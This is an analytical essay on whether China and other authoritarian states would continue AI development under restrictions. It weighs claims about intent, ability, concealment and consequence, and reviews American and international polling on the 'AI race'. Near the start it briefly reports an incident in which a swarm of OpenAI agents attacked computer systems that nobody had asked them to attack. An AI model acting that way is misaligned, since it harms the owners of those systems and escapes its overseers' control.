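# Would authoritarian states keep building AI under restriction? How to assess the fear

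## The concern and the separate claims it contains

A common objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that if the United States and other open societies hold back their AI companies, China or another authoritarian state will carry on, openly or in secret, and end up ahead. The worry is mostly about China, because no other authoritarian state has an AI industry close to the American one. People who raise the objection also mention Russia and the Gulf monarchies, and cite the Soviet Union as a precedent.

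The objection entered high-level politics over three days in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. He argued that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress might outrun anyone's ability to control it. He also pointed to a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, but President Trump did not. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote Trump as saying the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way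 "because whoever wins AI wins". Beijing also dismissed the essay on Monday.

Trump and Amodei share the fear but disagree about slowing down. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces Trump's refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China, and adds that Congress was divided and inactive. Amodei supports a limited slowdown that would start with American companies, then include the democracies, and finally authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ruled out a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The fear probably contains more than one claim, since it is used to support two opposed policies.

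### The basic terms

Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting the program until it performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. That level rises over time, so a frontier model can fall behind within months.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Recent progress has come from more compute, better algorithms and larger datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a review by more than 100 experts. Compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Chips fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, and one state can refuse to sell them to another, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email.

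Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods to other countries or require a licence to sell them. In AI, the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep both from China. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the internet.

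A state is authoritarian if its rulers do not face free competitive elections and if press, courts and opposition cannot freely check them. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts for its Liberal Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, freedom of speech and association, and the strength of legislative and judicial checks on the executive. The institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts China and Saudi Arabia in the lowest of four categories, closed autocracy. It classifies Russia as an electoral autocracy, a state whose elections are not free and fair. The other widely used index, Freedom in the World, is published by the American organisation Freedom House and scores political rights and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom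 House’s Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide* describes the 2026 edition as the starkest yet on the decline of democracy.

Neither index supports dividing the world cleanly into two camps. Nord and colleagues count 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side. The United States is far from that line, but the V-Dem Institute reported that its score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and its rank from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account explain most of the fall. A free press and legislative oversight are two of the main ways people find out what a government is doing.

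That last quality, openness to scrutiny, is the extent to which citizens and outsiders can see and check what a government and its companies do. It often matters more here than the form of government, and it is only loosely associated with democracy. No index of democracy measures whether an inspector could enter a data centre, and AI companies in open states keep a good deal to themselves. The first step of Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that an employee has, which would be unnecessary if outsiders could already see how American companies train their models.

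### Three kinds of restriction

People who say that China "would carry on under restriction" may mean any of three situations, and a government has different reasons for acting in each.

An imposed restriction is a limit that other states place on a country, such as export controls or sanctions. The country never agreed to it, so continuing to build AI breaks no promise. China has responded to the chip controls by trying to do without foreign chips. In April 2026 the vice premier Ding Xuexiang said that Chinese AI needed the confidence to "withstand any containment or suppression". Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) links the speech to the lack of Chinese imports of the H200, an American AI chip that Chinese customers had ordered. If that reading is right, Beijing was willing to give up some speed in the short run for independence later, which shows a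 different sort of determination from building AI as fast as possible.

A domestic restriction is a limit a government places on AI developers in its own country. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), although the rules do not cover changes a company makes after release. A government "carries on" under its own restriction if it exempts favoured laboratories or the military, or drops the rule once it becomes burdensome.

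An agreed restriction is a limit that two or more states accept together, such as a treaty or a joint pause. It is the only one of the three that a government can cheat on in the ordinary sense, because the other two involve no promise to another government.

Evidence about one of these situations is a poor guide to the others. Ding's speech is good evidence of how Beijing treats a limit that a rival sets for China alone, but poor evidence of how it would treat one that also held back the United States. Ding's reason for pressing on was outside pressure, and a shared limit would remove some of that pressure. The release reviews can mislead in the opposite direction. They show a government willing to delay its own companies, but it does so for its own purposes, and foreign governments get no assurance from the reviews.

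In another case, the authoritarian state is under no restriction. If Congress slowed American companies by law and nothing else changed, a Chinese company that kept training larger models would be breaking no rule and would have nothing to hide. Trump's objection is about this case, and so is the simplest form of the public fear, though people often express it as a fear of cheating.

### Five claims

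With the situations separated, the concern itself divides into five claims:

1. Intent: the authoritarian state wants to continue.
2. Ability: it can continue, at a level that matters.
3. Concealment: it could hide the fact that it was continuing.
4. Difference: it would do this more than an open state would in the same position.
5. Consequence: its continuing would cause the harm that people fear.

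Someone can be nearly certain of one of these claims and have no grounds for another. Not every version of the fear depends on all five. The claim about concealment matters only if the activity is forbidden, and someone who would be equally alarmed by a democratic rival doesn't need the claim that authoritarian states differ from democracies.

Evidence of intent comes from plans, budgets and official statements, and there is plenty of it for China. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Lawfare describes Chinese AI as "first and foremost" a state-led initiative. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and that local governments attract AI businesses with funding and rent cuts. Much of this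 evidence, though, shows a wish to put AI into factories and offices. A government could strongly want that and still have little enthusiasm for building systems that improve themselves, which is the part of AI development that Amodei most wants to slow.

Restraint that requires a sacrifice would be evidence against an intent to keep building AI, for example if China held back a capable model over safety worries or offered to limit its own laboratories. Official expressions of worry are weaker evidence. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security wrote in September of six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Rulers who think AI might weaken their hold on power have a motive for caution that is independent of American wishes. Evidently, they can still reject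 a slowdown in the same week that they express this worry.

The dispute about ability is over whether China could reach or pass the frontier while other states withhold chips, not whether it could keep training models at all. Large training runs on Chinese-made chips would suggest that it could, as would Chinese models that trail the best American ones by a steady or shrinking interval. A widening interval or continued dependence on foreign hardware would suggest that it could not. The evidence is currently mixed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, judges that the controls impose measurable costs and that Chinese firms are not cleanly getting around them at the frontier. It adds that adaptation is now "institutionalized", so further tightening would achieve less. Supporters of the controls cite a two-generation gap in hardware, and projections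 that a Chinese equivalent of the H200 will arrive in 2028, as proof that the policy delays China. Both views could be right, because whether a delay of a few years counts as a success depends on what the controls were meant to achieve.

The case for concealment would rest on past programmes that governments hid for years, and on technical reasons to think that an AI programme leaves few traces. The case against it would rest on anything that makes a large programme hard to hide, such as power demand, chip purchases or engineers who might talk. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, and Amodei concedes that verifying authoritarian governments' compliance is a serious difficulty. Low openness to scrutiny makes concealment easier, but it also makes the absence of visible signs weak evidence either way. An outsider would expect to see no sign of a secret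 programme in a closed country if none existed, and might well see none if one did. Anyone who treats that absence as a sign of hiding has made the claim immune to evidence, and ought to give it less weight for that reason.

People most often leave out the claim about difference, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. Testing it requires applying the same test to authoritarian and open states, starting with a base rate, or how often something happened in comparable past cases. If authoritarian governments had broken arms agreements at twice the rate of democratic ones, that would support the claim, while equal rates would count heavily against it. The September episode shows no difference in intent, since the American president turned down a slowdown as firmly as Beijing did. Euronews describes Washington, too, as set on dominating AI, and cites a July cable in which the Secretary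 of State told American diplomats to promote American AI products and argue against "AI sovereignty" in Europe.

Open and authoritarian governments seem more likely to differ in what happens after they make a decision. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can obstruct or expose an open government that decides to break its word, and an authoritarian government faces much less of that. However, Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted by The News International, thinks the Chinese government's authority over infrastructure and business may leave China better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster. The same authority could also enforce a slowdown, if the leadership wanted one.

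The remaining claim is about consequence, and people fear at least two distinct harms. One is that the authoritarian state gets ahead and uses its lead to dominate everyone else. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. His questions challenge the race narrative, the account of AI as a contest between states that one side will win, often put as "Whoever wins AI wins". Supporting the domination claim would require evidence of how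 a modest lead becomes permanent. Evidence that rivals usually close such gaps within months would weaken it.

If, to use invented numbers, the leader is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year while the follower keeps its pace, the leader loses six months of progress and its lead shrinks to two months. If the slowdown lasts only six months, the lead shrinks to five months. So even a rival that certainly carries on may not overtake, and the size of the existing gap matters as much as the rival's character. This calculation also assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, which is doubtful. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, a technique known as distillation.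 China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. To the extent that followers learn from the leader's models, slowing the leader would slow them too.

The other harm is an accident in which a developer loses control of a powerful system. This risk depends less on who is ahead than on how careful laboratories are if they keep building AI. Euronews reports that some industry observers think many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. If so, chip controls reduce the first harm but may add to the second.

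How bad each kind of error would be also depends on the consequence claim. In a false alarm, the open states act on an untrue fear and refuse to slow down, although the rival would have slowed with them. In a miss, they ignore a true fear and slow down, and the rival takes the lead. Someone who thinks a lead means permanent domination will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Someone who thinks the greater danger is an accident in a rushed laboratory, in any country, will consider a false alarm the worse error.

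### Declining an agreement and breaking one

"China has not agreed to slow down" and "China would cheat on an agreement" are very different claims, as the events of September show, though it is easy to infer the second from the first.

The first claim was true on 14 September 2026, and anyone could check it by reading what Chinese officials had said. A signed text or a formal counter-offer would have made it false. The second claim is about how the Chinese government would act after signing. Assessing it would take evidence that a press conference does not provide, such as how that government has behaved under comparable agreements, what it would gain by breaking this one, and how likely the other side would be to catch it.

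The refusal also had an explanation that does not involve bad faith. The proposal came from the head of a company, who in the same essay asked Washington to keep withholding chips, and the American president had spoken against slowing down the day before. The News International notes that Amodei wanted the democracies' lead over autocracies to be as large as possible, and that some analysts already regard the export controls as pacing forced on China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. A government that intended to keep its promises could turn down those terms. Su described China as "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, which leaves open how it would respond to a different one.

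The same inference also fails when applied to the United States. Trump rejected a slowdown too, but hardly anyone concluded that his government would sign an AI treaty and then secretly violate it. It might, but his remarks that Sunday are not evidence that it would.

An open refusal to sign is, if anything, weak evidence that a government does not plan to cheat. If Beijing were confident of hiding a forbidden programme, its best move would be to sign, because the United States would slow down, China would not, and the gap would close. By refusing, it gives up that advantage. But a government might also refuse because it will not admit inspectors, or because it expects the Americans to slow down anyway. A signature would also be weak evidence of good faith, since a government that planned to cheat would have reason to sign. In November Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline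 with China for reporting AI incidents. A government gives up very little by joining a hotline, whether or not it would respect a limit on training. Agreeing to inspection would be more informative, because a government that meant to cheat would have to be very sure of its hiding places before it let inspectors in.

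## What the public believes about rival states' AI, and where those beliefs come from

Opinion polls can show which parts of the fear people hold and how firmly, but they can't predict what the Chinese government would do under a treaty, since respondents have no inside knowledge of that government. Much of the argument over a slowdown depends on whether China would break an agreement, yet pollsters have seldom asked Americans about this. They have often asked who is ahead in AI and how much it matters.

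### Who people think is ahead

In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, three times the 12% who said the United States was. Another 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew published the question's wording with the results. It was neutral and gave people without an opinion an easy way to say so.

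Another poll had the opposite result. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Among its American respondents, Futurism reports, 51% said the United States was leading, 24% said China and 25% did not know. GZERO Media (2026) covered the poll on 22 June, the day Pew Research Center's survey opened, so the two were probably conducted close together. Pew offered a tie as an answer, while Public First's figures add up to 100% without one. That explains only part of the gap, because even if everyone who called the two countries equal had picked the United States instead, the share naming it in Pew's survey would have been just 30%. The rest presumably comes from differences in wording or in who answered. Many respondents were probably guessing.

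In 11 of the 15 countries Public First surveyed, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in each of the 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the share in Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40%". China still led the United States in those three countries, but it may well have fallen short of a majority. In Germany, only 23% put the United States ahead.

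More US voters think the United States is ahead of China in military and economic strength than think the reverse. Napolitan News (2026) found in May that 62% thought the United States had the stronger military and 8% thought China did. On the economy, the United States led by 42% to 22%. AI is an exception, and was one long before the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot topped the American app charts in January 2025. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked each respondent in a survey of Americans to rate either American or Chinese AI research. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* shows that 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, while 52% rated Chinese research that highly. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that news stories about China catching up might explain the result, but did not test this.

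Believing that China is ahead in AI is also different from worrying about it. In the Pew Research Center survey, 43% of Democrats and Democratic leaners said China was more advanced, compared with 30% of Republicans. Yet 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 34% of Democrats. If people worried mainly because they thought the United States was losing, Democrats should be the more worried party.

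### What people would give up to stay ahead

The Associated Press-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half gave promoting innovation the same rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Competition with China is therefore a concern, but a lower priority than control. Like most polls, this one let people rate every goal as important, and it did not ask which they would choose if they couldn't have both control and competition.

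Other pollsters did make respondents choose, and their results vary greatly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about safety standards that might slow development, without mentioning China as a possible downside. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that set careful development against speed. TIME describes in detail a choice offered to voters in June 2024 by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates a more cautious path. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research ran from 3 to 7 April 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026.

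| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if that slows AI development | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Develop carefully to manage risks | Develop rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Use the American lead to stop any country building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and tests | Build as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
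| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China | Avoid stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slow down and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk | Do not accept that price | Split |

Caution gets the most support when it carries no disadvantage against China. The Fox News question let respondents choose careful development without being told that it meant losing. The AI Policy Institute's cautious option also held back every other country, which removes the fear of rivals pulling ahead. The Politico poll mentioned the disadvantage, and opinion divided. But Change Research mentioned it too and still found a majority for stricter rules, so the disadvantage alone doesn't determine how people answer. Stricter rules may sound milder than slowing down.

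The Politico result seems odd at first, because 63% of respondents in the same poll said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, which is a strange risk to take for a lead. Perhaps many of them did not mean it very literally. Or they may have expected China to build the dangerous system anyway, in which case an American slowdown would give up the lead without removing the danger. Someone who reasons that way might readily accept a slowdown that also bound China. In March 2025, Change Research found majority support both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI development, a combination close to Amodei's position.

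The answers a poll offers also affect its result. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. A year later, Quinnipiac University, which has no such campaign, offered four positions. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Much of the support for a pause evidently comes from people who would choose something milder if the pollster offered it. A sponsor can usually get a number that suits it by choosing the options, without falsifying anything.

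### Whether people expect China to cheat

The survey most relevant to the fear of cheating comes from America's New Majority Project, a polling project associated with Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. It found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% of Americans placed a great deal of trust in the CCP.

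The project's summary is undated, but it discusses a White House document from 2022 and was online by July 2024, so the interviews took place before DeepSeek's breakthrough and at least two years before the slowdown debate of September 2026. The project's sponsor also had a use for the results. The summary divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority" and, under the heading "How to use this data", advises that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions on American AI.

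Even so, the 74% is plausible. Two-thirds of Democrats gave the same answer, and a neutral pollster would probably also find widespread distrust. But the project does not report a matching question about whether the American government would comply, so the result does not support the claim that authoritarian states differ from open ones. It also does not separate trust in a promise from trust in a promise that inspectors can check. Someone who distrusts Beijing might still be happy with an agreement that inspectors could verify.

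Other surveys suggest that many Americans do want international arrangements. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half chose a category combining treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental groups, ahead of national governments and companies. The sample was small, and the category is so broad that it is hard to know what people had in mind. In the 2018 survey that GovAI published, Americans on average put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate at 48% for making AI systems follow human values and 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates civil liberties. People who give answers like these are unsure about China rather than certain that it will cheat.

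### What people in China think

Much less is known about opinion in China, where Public First did not poll. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published a survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two leading academic institutions, and noted that public survey data on Chinese attitudes to AI was rare. Many of these elite students will go on to influential jobs, but they do not represent the population well.

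Two larger academic studies did. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. They also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compared pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random, so that the effect of each feature could be measured separately. In the seven countries combined, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. In China, the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish reliably from chance.

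Chinese respondents also preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries leaned towards international rules. This looks more like a difference between the two AI powers and everyone else than one between authoritarian and open societies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest the same reading, and compare it with trade and environmental policy, where opinion also follows a country's competitive position.

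The results on military AI are similar. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 and asked how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Overall support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European samples. Taiwan is a democracy under threat from China, so form of government can hardly be the main reason people support military AI. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country.

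Chinese answers need some extra caution, because people in a state that punishes dissent may avoid contradicting official policy, even in an online survey. Neither study tested how respondents react to a rival's behaviour, so it is unclear whether ordinary Chinese people fear that Washington would sign an agreement and carry on in secret, as Americans fear Beijing would.

### Where the worry comes from

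People might worry about Chinese AI because of what they know about AI or what they already think about China. The best evidence for the second explanation comes from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which analyzes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. Overall, the two sets of answers were nearly identical. 37% of respondents gave the top score for the importance of American leadership and 38% for concern about Chinese leadership, and 72% gave at least a 6 on each scale.

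RAND compared people by how familiar they said they were with AI applications, adjusting for sex, education and age. The more familiar people were, the more importance they gave to American leadership. Their concern about Chinese leadership rose only slightly with familiarity, and RAND did not treat that rise as meaningful. RAND concluded that the concern comes from broader views of competition with China, not from fears about AI in particular.

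That inference is a little weak, as inferences from a missing relationship always are. Importance ratings rose with familiarity even though as many people gave the maximum score for importance as for concern, so a lack of room at the top of the scale is unlikely to explain why concern did not rise. A more serious gap is that RAND did not report what the same people thought of China in general. If those with the worst opinion of China were also the most worried about Chinese AI, at every level of knowledge, the explanation would be much more secure.

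In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of both chatbot users and non-users said China was more advanced, so the belief did not vary with chatbot use. Age matters more. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called American leadership extremely or very important, against 26% of those under 30. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 43% of all respondents saw a Chinese lead as a greater danger than rapid American development, but only 23% of Generation Z did, even though young people are not the group with the least experience of AI.

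Jungherr and colleagues asked people in nine countries how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Distrust of China was not associated with more or less support for military AI in any of the countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, but moving from complete trust to complete distrust added only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. General suspicion of China might make people uneasy about its AI without changing what they want their own armed forces to do. Still, if that suspicion strongly shaped public thinking about AI, some trace of it ought to have appeared in these results.

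In the same study, Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw AI as risky would oppose military AI, but found that they were slightly more in favour of it. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which each state arms for its own safety and so alarms the others, which arm in turn. A person who thinks AI is dangerous, and assumes that other states are building it, may conclude that their own side needs it too. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may just think AI is important in every respect. The researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the security dilemma explanation is right, warnings about the dangers of AI could increase support for racing, at least among people who assume that rivals are building military AI.

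Opinion of China varies widely between countries, and Americans are not typical. In most of the 36 countries that Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed between February and May, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. If worry about Chinese AI comes from general views of China, it should be weaker in those countries. But Public First's results suggest the connection is loose. The Next Web reports that people who see China as the most capable AI power do not necessarily trust it the most.

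### Whether a message about China changes minds

The America's New Majority Project asked its question about American AI policy twice. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing as quickly as possible rose to 33%. The undecided share hardly changed, so the net shift was almost entirely from limits to faster development.

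A change of that size would matter in any election, but a before-and-after question is a poor way to measure it. No comparison group was asked the same question twice without any mention of China, so some of the change might have happened anyway, if only because people reconsider when asked again. Respondents can also guess which answer the second question is meant to produce, and some will give it. The wording seems to have changed as well, from policies that "allow" rapid development to policies that "enable Americans" to develop AI as quickly as possible, which sounds more appealing. And respondents heard only one side, whereas in a real campaign someone would argue that a race is dangerous too. The project noted that rapid development remained a minority position even after the shift.

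Zhang and Dafoe used a better design in 2018. According to AI Impacts, their sample consisted of 2,000 Americans, whom they selected from 2,387 online responses to match the population. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A random group then went straight to the questions. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

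- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. Because respondents were randomly assigned their articles, any difference between the groups beyond random noise must come from what they read.

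Only the Musk article clearly changed respondents' views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably increase support for military investment, and Hawking's appeal had no clear effect. GovAI's explanation is that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Most respondents did not see them that way. On average, they weakly agreed with both statements, and agreement with one was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (-0.05).

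This result doesn't necessarily contradict the partisan poll, where mentioning China shifted opinion by about 15 points. Every respondent in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already learned that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured what an extra argument adds once people have accepted the race as a fact. It couldn't measure the effect of the race story itself, which a campaigner would most like to know. It is also weak evidence for a theory of persuasion, because only one of the three messages worked, and the Hawking article failed despite carrying the same warning about war. The experiment also dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

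The newer experiments do not directly test whether a rival's cooperation changes support for a slowdown. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the aims and level of regulation, but not whether a rival state also complied. Jungherr and colleagues did not randomise any information about rivals, though they cite earlier work linking perceived competition to support for military AI. A direct test would tell one random group that China had accepted inspections, tell another that it had refused, tell a third nothing, and ask all of them about a slowdown. If support rose sharply in the first group, most of the opposition to slowing down would depend on China's behaviour, and a credible agreement could remove it. If support did not change, people would have other reasons to oppose a slowdown and would be citing China mainly because it is a convenient argument.

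### How the race narrative spread

The American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the AI policy publication Transformer. American technology and defence circles immediately noticed the national AI plan China released that year. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

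Companies soon found other uses for the fear of Chinese AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if American innovation in areas such as facial recognition were restricted, the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

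Opponents of regulation used the same argument. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason to relax copyright rules for training data. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. "Leading the Future", a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

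Politicians had reasons of their own to repeat the story. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". People also use the story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to withhold chips from China so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. The Biden administration tightened export controls, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips. People can keep telling the story when policy changes because it doesn't define winning.

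The media contribute to these beliefs partly through repetition. Newspapers sold the space for the advertisements and sponsored articles, and reporters covered the warnings as news. Polls also contribute. Quinnipiac's release introduces its results with the words "as the U.S. and China race to develop AI systems", and readers may well take a headline announcing that the world thinks China is winning as news about AI rather than about public opinion.

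It is unclear how much all this has influenced the public. Americans already rated Chinese AI research above their own in 2018, early in the campaign. Zhang and Dafoe's pro-race article changed very little. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which suggests those leaders would struggle to persuade them. The narrative's influence is more visible in Washington, where lobbyists can address a few hundred people directly.

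### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, has made the most sustained case against the political use of the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the central idea behind that use the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that states compete over AI, and asks whether giving up oversight delivers what its supporters promise.

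Advocates of fewer AI safeguards promise a lasting lead over rival states, but Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Advocates also promise faster innovation, but Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. They promise greater security too, but fewer safeguards make it easier for anyone to use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and more likely that developers will build systems they can't control. If every country reasons as these advocates do about its rivals, all of them drop their safeguards and none is safer.

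The argument about the lead is the most relevant here, and it supports both sides. If advantages disappear within months, a Chinese lead would be short-lived, but the United States could also lose its own lead during even a fairly brief slowdown. The claim about innovation has a different weakness. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and a law that requires safety tests has little in common with one that halts training. Abiri makes a reasonable case that a country can adopt moderate safety rules without losing the race, but this does not address the fear of what would happen under a pause.

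The idea may also be self-fulfilling. In the summer of 2025, Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures, Transformer reports. One conversation proves little, but the effect is plausible because hawks in each government can quote hawks in the other.

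### Why self-interest does not settle the matter

Defenders of the race narrative can fairly reply that a claim may be true even if it benefits the person making it. Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It argues separately that they have misread China's priorities. Evidence about China would have to support that argument, regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

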